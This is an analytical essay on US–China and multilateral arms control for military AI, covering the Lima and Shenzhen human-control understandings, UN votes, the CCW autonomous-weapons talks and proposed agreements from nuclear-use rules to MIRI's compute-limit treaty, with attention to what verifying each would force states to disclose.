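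On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Eight days later, neither side had explained how the understanding on military operations would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

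Some observers doubt that Beijing wants more than talk. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says the year's summits achieved Xi's goal of dragging things out. If he is right, vagueness suits China. It also suits the American president, who told the same gathering of leaders that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An unwritten understanding lets each president claim an achievement without changing anything in his armed forces.

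### Declarations on responsible use

Larger groups of states have produced longer texts. In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review military AI for compliance with the law, test it, train the people who use it, and make sure they can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

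The declaration is not binding, and it lets each state decide what information about its practices is appropriate to release. Competent armed forces would want to take many of the declaration's measures anyway, because untested software is as dangerous to them as to anyone else. The declaration could still make accidents less likely if it leads armed forces to carry out these measures more carefully.

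The Netherlands and South Korea have promoted a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the Seoul summit in 2024, around 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 states present signed a declaration of 20 principles on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* names Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and two nuclear-armed states, France and Britain, among the main signatories.

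The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also encourage states to share information on national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Because each government decides for itself what its security allows it to share, a state that published nothing could say it had followed the principle, and no other state could prove otherwise.

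This clause removes the trade-off between transparency and security by letting every state choose security. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the declaration does not force signatories to reveal secrets, but it also does not make a state that ignores it more likely to be caught. The clause might still be of some use if several governments described who reviews their weapons and when. Others would then have examples to copy, and a refusal to publish anything comparable would stand out more.

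The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. If he is right, a voluntary declaration can't solve the problem. But the signatories accepted little restraint, and the declaration calls for care in how states build and use these systems without limiting how many they build. Brekelmans also said that because Russia and China were moving fast, it was urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly.

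The United States would therefore have given up little by signing. Delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies for some of the hesitation. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those of earlier years. Both explanations are plausible. A government that stayed away because of a quarrel with its allies might accept the same principles elsewhere, but one that disliked concrete rules would probably resist them in any forum.

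### Votes at the United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions about military AI. One, on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command and control, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The other, which dealt more broadly with military AI and its effect on peace and security, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against the broader resolution, though it had supported one on the same general subject in 2024.

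General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. They don't oblige any state to disclose anything, and nobody checks whether states follow them. The votes show how support falls as a text becomes more specific. Of the states that voted for or against or abstained, 94 per cent supported the general resolution and 69 per cent supported the nuclear one.

Large majorities in UN votes are also a poor guide to what nuclear-armed states will accept. Only nine of the UN's 193 members have nuclear weapons. If the other 184 all voted to keep AI out of nuclear command, no command system would change. Their votes may still put some pressure on the nine, especially those that want other states to support their own proposals.

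The United States changed its vote after a change of president, and a single year is too short for the military facts to have changed much. The new vote fits Trump's dislike of international regulation better than it fits any new judgement about the dangers of AI. His government later announced the dialogue, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding, so it has not refused all restraint. All three are arrangements with one rival, and Washington can interpret them for itself, whereas well over a hundred states with no comparable weapons to give up have a say in a UN text.

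In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. According to A News, 163 states supported the call. The negotiations would have to take place in another body, where the main military powers could block them.

### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026 for their seventh review conference. After five days they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

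Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most states at the conference wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Under that wording, the experts may produce a treaty, a declaration or a list of good practices, whereas agreeing to negotiate a treaty would have meant accepting that there should be one.

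Supporters of a treaty argue that the weapons are spreading faster than the rules. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the technology was already in use on battlefields and called the mandate "watered-down". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive about the outcome than the campaigners because it keeps a binding treaty possible.

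The United States has argued in earlier rounds that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russia has also maintained that existing law is sufficient. The American point about precision is reasonable for some weapons and weighs against banning all of them, but it does not weigh against a rule for those that behave unpredictably. Existing law also prohibits commanders from attacking civilians but does not specify how well anyone must understand a machine before releasing it. Treaty supporters have not shown how one state could check another's compliance with a rule that depends on software.

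A treaty of this kind would also address only part of the danger to strategic stability. Its supporters are mainly concerned with protecting people in war. An uncrewed vessel that followed missile submarines without ever firing would harm nobody, and a drone that destroyed missile launchers precisely might satisfy every rule about civilians, but either could give a rival reason to launch its weapons early. A ban on unpredictable weapons would do more to prevent machines from starting clashes their commanders did not want.

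### What the armed forces are doing

Military programmes have continued alongside the diplomacy. On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi left Washington, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports both the plan and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding. The plan is compatible with that account, because a human commander can order a major operation and then leave thousands of drones to carry it out.

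China has not stopped either, and nothing it has agreed with Washington requires it to slow work on its undersea surveillance network. Outsiders know less about Chinese programmes because China announces less. Judged by public announcements, the United States would therefore appear to be automating faster even if China were.

American law could eventually make the promise of human control firmer. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November. A law would be harder to abandon than a remark in a television interview, and Chinese officials could read it. But much of its effect would depend on secret military procedures.

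The two countries are also competing over the technology. According to Mint, the Trump administration moved in the week of the summit to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. On the day he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also said that the United States must stay ahead. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi had called during his visit to Washington for the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

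Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, those aims are compatible. But the competition limits what the two countries can agree on. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", meaning super intelligence. A government that believes this expects an enormous gain from getting ahead. In the bargaining model, a larger gain means that deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection, which may be more than any inspection could provide.

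### What a promise reveals

Biden and Trump disagree about most international rules, yet each reached some understanding with Xi that people should stay in control. This suggests that the American interest in human control does not depend on who is president and that China shares it, at least in general terms. Both governments also want warning of each other's AI accidents, enough that they announced a channel for such warnings while they were tightening or resisting controls on chips.

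None of these steps restricts the search for missile submarines or mobile launchers, although that use of AI could do the most to undermine a second-strike capability. Governments have promised restraint where they had little to lose, and have avoided discussing uses of AI that might give them a valuable secret advantage. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict this pattern, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that few of the diplomats in these meetings know what their own navies can do.

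The diplomatic record cannot show whether states are complying. No government has publicly accused another of breaking the Lima promise, but that is weak evidence of compliance, because the promise covers software inside command posts and a violation would probably be invisible from outside. Even if a spy confirmed that humans controlled every Chinese and American nuclear weapon, that would not show the promise had any effect, since both armed forces may have preferred human control anyway.

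A signature is better evidence that a government will keep a promise if governments that plan to break it are less willing to sign. Suppose half of all governments intend to keep a promise and half do not. If the promise requires no disclosure, perhaps 90 per cent of the honest governments and 80 per cent of the dishonest ones sign it. The chance that a signatory is honest is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before it signed. If the promise instead required checks that only 20 per cent of the dishonest governments would risk, and 90 per cent of the honest ones still signed, the chance would rise to about 82 per cent. But checks would also deter some honest governments with secrets to protect. If only half of the honest governments signed, the chance would fall to about 71 per cent, and the other half would be outside the agreement.

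## Proposed agreements and what each would make states disclose

Checks on compliance can drive away honest governments, and how many depends on what they would have to disclose. Experts have proposed several kinds of agreement on military AI, and the evidence these would require ranges from almost nothing to a register of a country's most advanced chips.

| Design | What states would limit | Who gains most by cheating | What would show compliance | What that evidence exposes |
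|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorisation of nuclear use | Launches without a human decision | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike | Almost nothing visible from outside | Launch procedures and how long they take |
| No cyber operations against nuclear command | Intrusions into networks that control nuclear weapons | A state preparing a disarming strike | The victim's own search for intruders | Which networks matter and how well the victim guards them |
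| Rules and a hotline for autonomous systems | Dangerous behaviour near other forces | A state that wants to intimidate, or to shoot first | How the craft visibly behave | How the craft react to provocation |
| Limits on tracking retaliatory forces | Sensors and drones near submarines and launchers | The state with the best sensors | Searches by the submarines' owner | Possibly where submarines patrol |
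| Checked limits on large AI systems | Computation used in training | A state that expects a decisive lead | Chip registers, inspections and monitoring | Where a country's large computing sites are and what they do |

### Human authorisation of nuclear use

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar rule for all nuclear-armed states in a CNAS study nearly four years before Biden and Xi made their promise in Lima. The rule would forbid any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons. They argue that a state would lose little if another party cheated, because most governments would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge.

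They are right that a government keeping the rule is at no military disadvantage if its rival secretly automates. The rival's automated system might malfunction and fire at it, but that danger would exist without the agreement too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that each state has an interest in human control of its adversary's weapons, even if it has little trust in the people who control them.

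States would also have limited reason to cheat, because a secret system deters nobody. A state that built one for deterrence would have to reveal it and so admit breaking the rule. It might still build one secretly to ensure it could retaliate. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a state with such a system would be under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning. Without it, a government that feared losing its leaders might fire sooner. This is a serious objection to the rule because it applies to the vulnerable states that Horowitz expects to be most tempted by automation.

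The rule also needs a clearer definition of human control. In a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argues that a human's role is often no more than formal approval, and that states should be able to demonstrate real control. But if a state declared that two officers always have at least six minutes to examine a warning, its rival would know how fast an attack must be to arrive before they decide. A safer disclosure would describe which steps need a person and what happens if nobody answers, without giving times. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommends that working-level experts settle what human control means in practice.

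Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a ban on uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. They knew of no state that had any in 2021. Outsiders could partly check compliance because a bomber without a cockpit looks different from one with a crew, though inspectors might still have to confirm that an uncrewed one carried no nuclear weapons. The ban would cover only craft that can return from a mission, so it would presumably exclude Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

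### No cyber operations against nuclear command

In his response to Sisson, Colin Kahl, an American participant in the same dialogue, proposes adding a second promise to the Lima statement. The United States and China would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications.

A victim that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A ban on all interference would therefore be easier to apply than a ban only on interference that uses AI. The parties would also have to agree on which networks it covers. Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that jams a communications satellite to win a battle at sea might also cut off its opponent's nuclear forces.

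A list of protected networks would make clear which ones were off limits to intrusion, but it would also be a list of targets. If a state left its most secret network off the list, an attacker could claim that the agreement allowed an intrusion there. The parties could instead protect functions, such as passing on a launch order, without naming the equipment. That would disclose less but leave more room to argue about which networks were covered.

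Spying is a further difficulty because the victim can't safely tell it from sabotage. The United States might want to read messages in a Chinese command network to learn whether humans really control the weapons. Banning spying too would make accidents less likely, but would also remove one of the few ways to check the rule on human authorisation.

Detection would probably be weak. If a victim found 30 per cent of intrusions and could confidently identify the culprit in half of those cases, it could respond to only 15 per cent of intrusions, whereas the numerical example of Coe and Vaynman's model required a 39 per cent chance of detection. A complaint might also show the intruder how the victim had found it. The 2021 CNAS study finds no clearly shared interests among the major powers in cyberspace, and the think tank's 2026 article criticises China's compliance with a 2015 bilateral cybersecurity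 deal. A pledge might still make officials more cautious about treating nuclear networks as ordinary intelligence targets, but no government should relax its defences because of it.

### Rules and a hotline for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre also propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They model it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on maritime prize law, much older rules for warships and privateers that acted largely on their own. Like the 1972 agreement, it would govern behaviour that other navies can see.

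The best rules would be ones that a state harms itself by breaking. For example, every state could declare that its autonomous craft will fire only after being fired at. If all complied, no autonomous craft would start a fight. The rule may be easier to keep for drones than for crewed ships, because a government can more easily accept the loss of a drone. But states would be under strong pressure to break it if the first shot usually decided the outcome. Prize law failed under similar pressure in the First World War, because submarines had to surface and risk attack to obey it.

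An opponent could also exploit what it learned from the rules. If a drone boat always turned away from any vessel within 500 metres, a few fishing boats could drive it out of a strait. States could reduce this problem by agreeing only to ban certain actions, such as aiming weapons at others, and keeping their craft's other reactions secret. Lights or radio signals could show that a craft was autonomous, but a state might mark a remotely piloted craft as autonomous to excuse a deliberate collision.

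Kahl would require a human to authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one navy shadows another. He also proposes that states give advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and exchange documents on how they test military AI, but not their code. The CNAS study warns that better testing would also give an adversary more effective weapons. A navy might therefore reasonably prefer that a rival test its ship-hunting drones badly, but errors in a rival's missile-warning software are surely more dangerous than the software working well.

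A hotline would help if a craft broke the rules by accident. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), by a scholar at Peking University, suggests that the two countries use such a channel to find out what is happening rather than to assign blame. Each message would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender was about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it. Kahl also proposes agreed methods for checking that a voice or text message is genuine, since AI could fake either.

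If an American drone ship ignored an order to return and hit a Chinese one, the United States could report within minutes that one vessel had failed, that it suspected a navigation fault, and that it was recalling every vessel of the same type. The recall would make the message more believable, because the United States would lose the use of those vessels and China could watch it happen. The United States would disclose that the vessels shared a fault, but not exactly what it was.

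This design comes closest to meeting all five requirements. The parties can describe forbidden behaviour, both gain from avoiding accidental clashes, and each can observe violations without inspectors. A navy can respond to a breach by demanding that its rival withdraw the vessels until they are fixed. The design might still fail, since incidents between the United States and China continued after they made agreements about encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014. But in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for new confidence-building measures that would cover military AI and draw on the 1972 agreement.

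### Limits on tracking retaliatory forces

Qi warns that AI-aided reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and strike its rival's deterrent forces, leaving the weaker side to "use it or lose it". Yet neither he nor Kahl proposes a limit on tracking. The reason may be military value, which CNAS's 2022 study of arms control, by Scharre and Megan Lamberth, finds is the most important influence on whether states want to restrict a weapon. A network that could find missile submarines would be extremely valuable.

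States could base a limit on Horowitz and Scharre's idea of areas closed to autonomous military systems. They suggest these might include other countries' exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the coast. If the rule also covered seabed sensors, it would help protect submarines that patrol near home, as Russian and Chinese ones generally do. American submarines would benefit less, so Washington would probably want something in return. It might also object that the rule restricted freedom of navigation.

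Banning sensors from a state's exclusive economic zone, which already appears on charts, would reveal much less than banning them from the area where its submarines patrol. If the submarines could be anywhere in 3 million km² of sea, and the state asked rivals to keep sensors out of the 300,000 km² where they patrol, it would cut the rivals' search area by nine-tenths. With a ban covering its economic zone, the state could search its own waters for forbidden sensors without admitting inspectors. However, reporting a discovery would show its rival how well it searches, and better software might let sensors outside the zone detect submarines further inside it.

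Land-based mobile missiles are harder to protect this way, because states use the same satellites to find them and to verify compliance with arms control agreements. A limit would have to be narrower, covering, for example, long-endurance drones that circle just outside a rival's borders.

### An illustration: studying tracking together

Governments can't judge whether such limits are worthwhile until they know how much AI improves tracking. Qi wants scholars from both countries to build shared knowledge about AI and strategic stability. Horowitz and Scharre also support unofficial talks, which they note are safe to hold but limited in what they can achieve because they commit governments to nothing. The following joint study uses invented forces and illustrative numbers to show what such contacts might produce.

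American and Chinese researchers invent two countries, Arden and Belmar. Belmar has 60 mobile launchers that travel at 60 km/h. Arden can fire 480 warheads at them. Each warhead takes ten minutes to arrive and disables any launcher within 5 km. As in the earlier calculation for mobile missiles, the number of warheads needed for each launcher rises with the square of the delay.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Warheads needed for each launcher | Launchers destroyed | Launchers left |
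|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 64 | 7 | 53 |
| 20 minutes | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| 14 minutes | About 8 | 60 | 0 |

If the delay falls from 40 minutes to 20, Belmar can still retaliate with half its launchers. If it falls to 14, Belmar loses every launcher that Arden has sighted. Arden's warheads take ten minutes to arrive, so the study must find out whether Arden could process an image, locate a launcher and order an attack in the remaining four.

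To measure this, the researchers hire civilian trucks in a third country and fit them with location trackers. Some trucks drive normally, and others use netting, bridges and decoys. The researchers buy satellite images of the area, and teams in both countries run the same published software on those images. The researchers could study submarines in a similar way, by towing an artificial sound source through a neutral country's waters.

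| Part of the study | What both sides share | What each side withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | The trucks' routes and hiding places | The routes and hiding places of its real launchers |
| Sensors | Commercial images and when they arrive | What its military satellites can see |
| Software | Published programs and their errors | Military programs and the data that trained them |
| Results | Search times and losses for the invented forces | What the calculation shows for its own forces |

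Because the published calculation uses invented forces, it can't show whether China's or America's real launchers would survive. Each government could find out privately by entering its own secret figures.

Four reviewers from each country and three from states without nuclear weapons approve the methods before the data arrive and check the results afterwards. Security officials in each government may remove up to two of the 20 proposed data sets at the start, but they can't change the findings. If Chinese officials removed the images of tunnels, however, the Americans might guess why. The three reviewers from non-nuclear states therefore collect the requests in secret and always remove five data sets, choosing the rest at random.

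Both governments agree in advance which findings would lead to talks on a limit. For talks to begin, the time needed to find a launcher and order an attack would have to fall below four minutes and stay there even when the trucks used decoys and netting. If cheap countermeasures restored the delay, each country could protect itself without an agreement. The gain in speed would also have to depend on something a rival could observe, such as drones near a border. If it came entirely from software, the danger would be real but a limit would be nearly impossible to check.

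The study could help an attacker, so the reviewers publish times and error rates but delete any programs trained on the trucks. It could also be falsely reassuring, because military satellites may be much better than commercial ones, so the teams should repeat the calculation with images that arrive, say, ten times as often.

### Checked limits on large AI systems

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superintelligence would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty.

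Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Each country would register the chips' location, type, number and connections within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. At that rate, in three years sixteen chips could do in about 27 days what now takes them two years. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

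Inspectors could have continuing physical access to the inspected state's chips and, in monitored training runs, to its training data, under rules meant to protect secrets. Rivals would also have an accurate list of sites to attack. Scher and colleagues partly intend this, because they want chips in places where other countries could disable them if their owner broke the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, anything that improves the inspecting state's position in a conflict makes a deal harder to reach. To accept this agreement, a government would have to fear superintelligence more than it feared its rival.

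Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could leak sensitive information and would give up America's technological lead, but they think a race would be worse. The draft's penalties range from sanctions to disrupting the forbidden work. A country that openly left the agreement could resume training quickly because the chips would still exist.

Even if every state complied fully, the agreement would not affect the hypothetical navy that trained sonar software on eight chips for two weeks. If the chips were H100s, the training would have used 112 chip-days, just short of the lower threshold of about 117, and eight chips would be too few to require a declaration.

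*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests limiting computation only in military AI, which would interfere less with business. Its argument depends on the hypothesis that computation predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, which the paper proposes to test. The sonar example gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis. Another obstacle, according to Kahl, is that outsiders struggle to tell which drones or satellites use AI at all. A state could also train a model in a civilian laboratory and hand it to the armed forces later. The paper also proposes that states agree on which code, data and logs inspectors may see, which would be useful under either kind of limit.

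### The case for doing without agreements

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia want to replace it and see no benefit in stability as Americans define it. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. By his account, American officials expected the ABM Treaty to discourage a missile build-up, but the largest Soviet build-up of missiles suited to attacking American forces came after the treaty.

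Qi partly supports the premise. He writes that China and the United States both hope to use AI to change the status quo in their favour, rather than merely preserve it. But rivals with opposite ambitions can still share an interest in avoiding war, as Schelling and Halperin argued, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted through the rest of the Cold War. The build-up after 1972 shows that the ABM Treaty did not produce general restraint, but nobody knows what Moscow would have built without it.

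Trachtenberg's argument is much stronger against limits on tracking submarines. A government that wants to change borders may find it useful that its rival fears for its submarines, and would not give up that advantage for stability. He accepts regular discussions, provided they don't turn into negotiations. A hotline needs more agreement than such discussions do, but a joint study might not.

Others would rather rely on a technological lead, because a state that is ahead doesn't depend on its rival's honesty and can negotiate from a stronger position. Horowitz and Scharre add that democracies are often more likely to keep agreements, so they could suffer more if the other side cheated. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommends that the United States simultaneously constrain China's military AI, keep its own at the cutting edge, and negotiate measures to reduce risk.

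A lead may not last long enough to make a country safe. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Pimpale thought a country would need two to five years to turn a large lead in AI into the weapons for a disarming strike. If both estimates are roughly right, the lead would disappear before the weapons were ready, unless AI sped up research enough to widen it. A lead also does not stop a rival's warning software from failing, and a lead in submarine tracking could make the weaker state more willing to automate or to fire early.

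A third alternative is to threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes it, states would sabotage a rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI before it succeeded. This is attractive because it requires no trust or inspectors and could restrain even the kind of government Trachtenberg describes.

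But the saboteur needs to know which project to attack. Suppose one of 101 large data centres houses a dangerous project. Intelligence agencies would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging it, but would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. On average, they would flag about six sites, of which about five were innocent. An attack on any of them could start the war the threat was meant to prevent, especially if the site also served nuclear warning systems. Fear of sabotage would also encourage states to hide their data centres. Inspections could clear the innocent sites, so the threat might work better alongside an agreement than instead of one. The threat of sabotage would hardly affect small programs such as sonar software.

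### Conduct rules or a treaty first

Kahl and the 2026 CNAS article propose starting with talks and rules of behaviour. The article argues that talks can also deliver firm warnings, and that Washington can promote responsible behaviour without constraining its own capabilities. This should reassure American critics who fear that diplomacy means giving way to Beijing, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what the United States was offering to give up.

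History gives some reason to start with conduct. Horowitz and Scharre recall that negotiators a century ago foresaw dangers from aircraft and poison gas but often wrote rules that did not fit the weapons as they developed. Experience with incidents could help governments avoid repeating that mistake. Scharre and Lamberth find that clear, simple rules are more likely to last and that even unwritten restraint sometimes works, so a treaty's legal form does not guarantee its success. But a vague code could use up the political will needed for a stronger agreement. Horowitz and Scharre warn that disputes over the details might lead states to set up competing forums, as happened with cyber operations.

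Scher and colleagues give the best reason to hurry towards a treaty. While governments negotiate, chips spread, states may build secret sites, and developers may train a dangerous model, whose use would be harder to monitor than its training. They still propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, because the political will for their full agreement does not exist.

Governments also have to choose which uses to address first. Sisson notes that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability of a crisis caused by military AI. One alternative she offers is to start with the systems closest to deployment, which would put drones ahead of ocean-wide tracking. Sun thinks this is practical but warns that a technology that is not yet mature might suddenly come into use, so he would keep monitoring the less mature technologies too.

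Whether a state can undo the harm seems at least as important. A state can recall a drone that behaves badly and correct its software, but it can't take back what a rival has learned about the sound of its submarines, or recover every copy of a trained model. If states spent a few years only on rules of behaviour, there could therefore be much less left to limit in tracking and the largest AI systems. The United States and China could instead agree not to place new sensors in each other's economic zones during a joint study of tracking. The freeze would end with the study, and either government could still refuse a treaty if it disliked the results.
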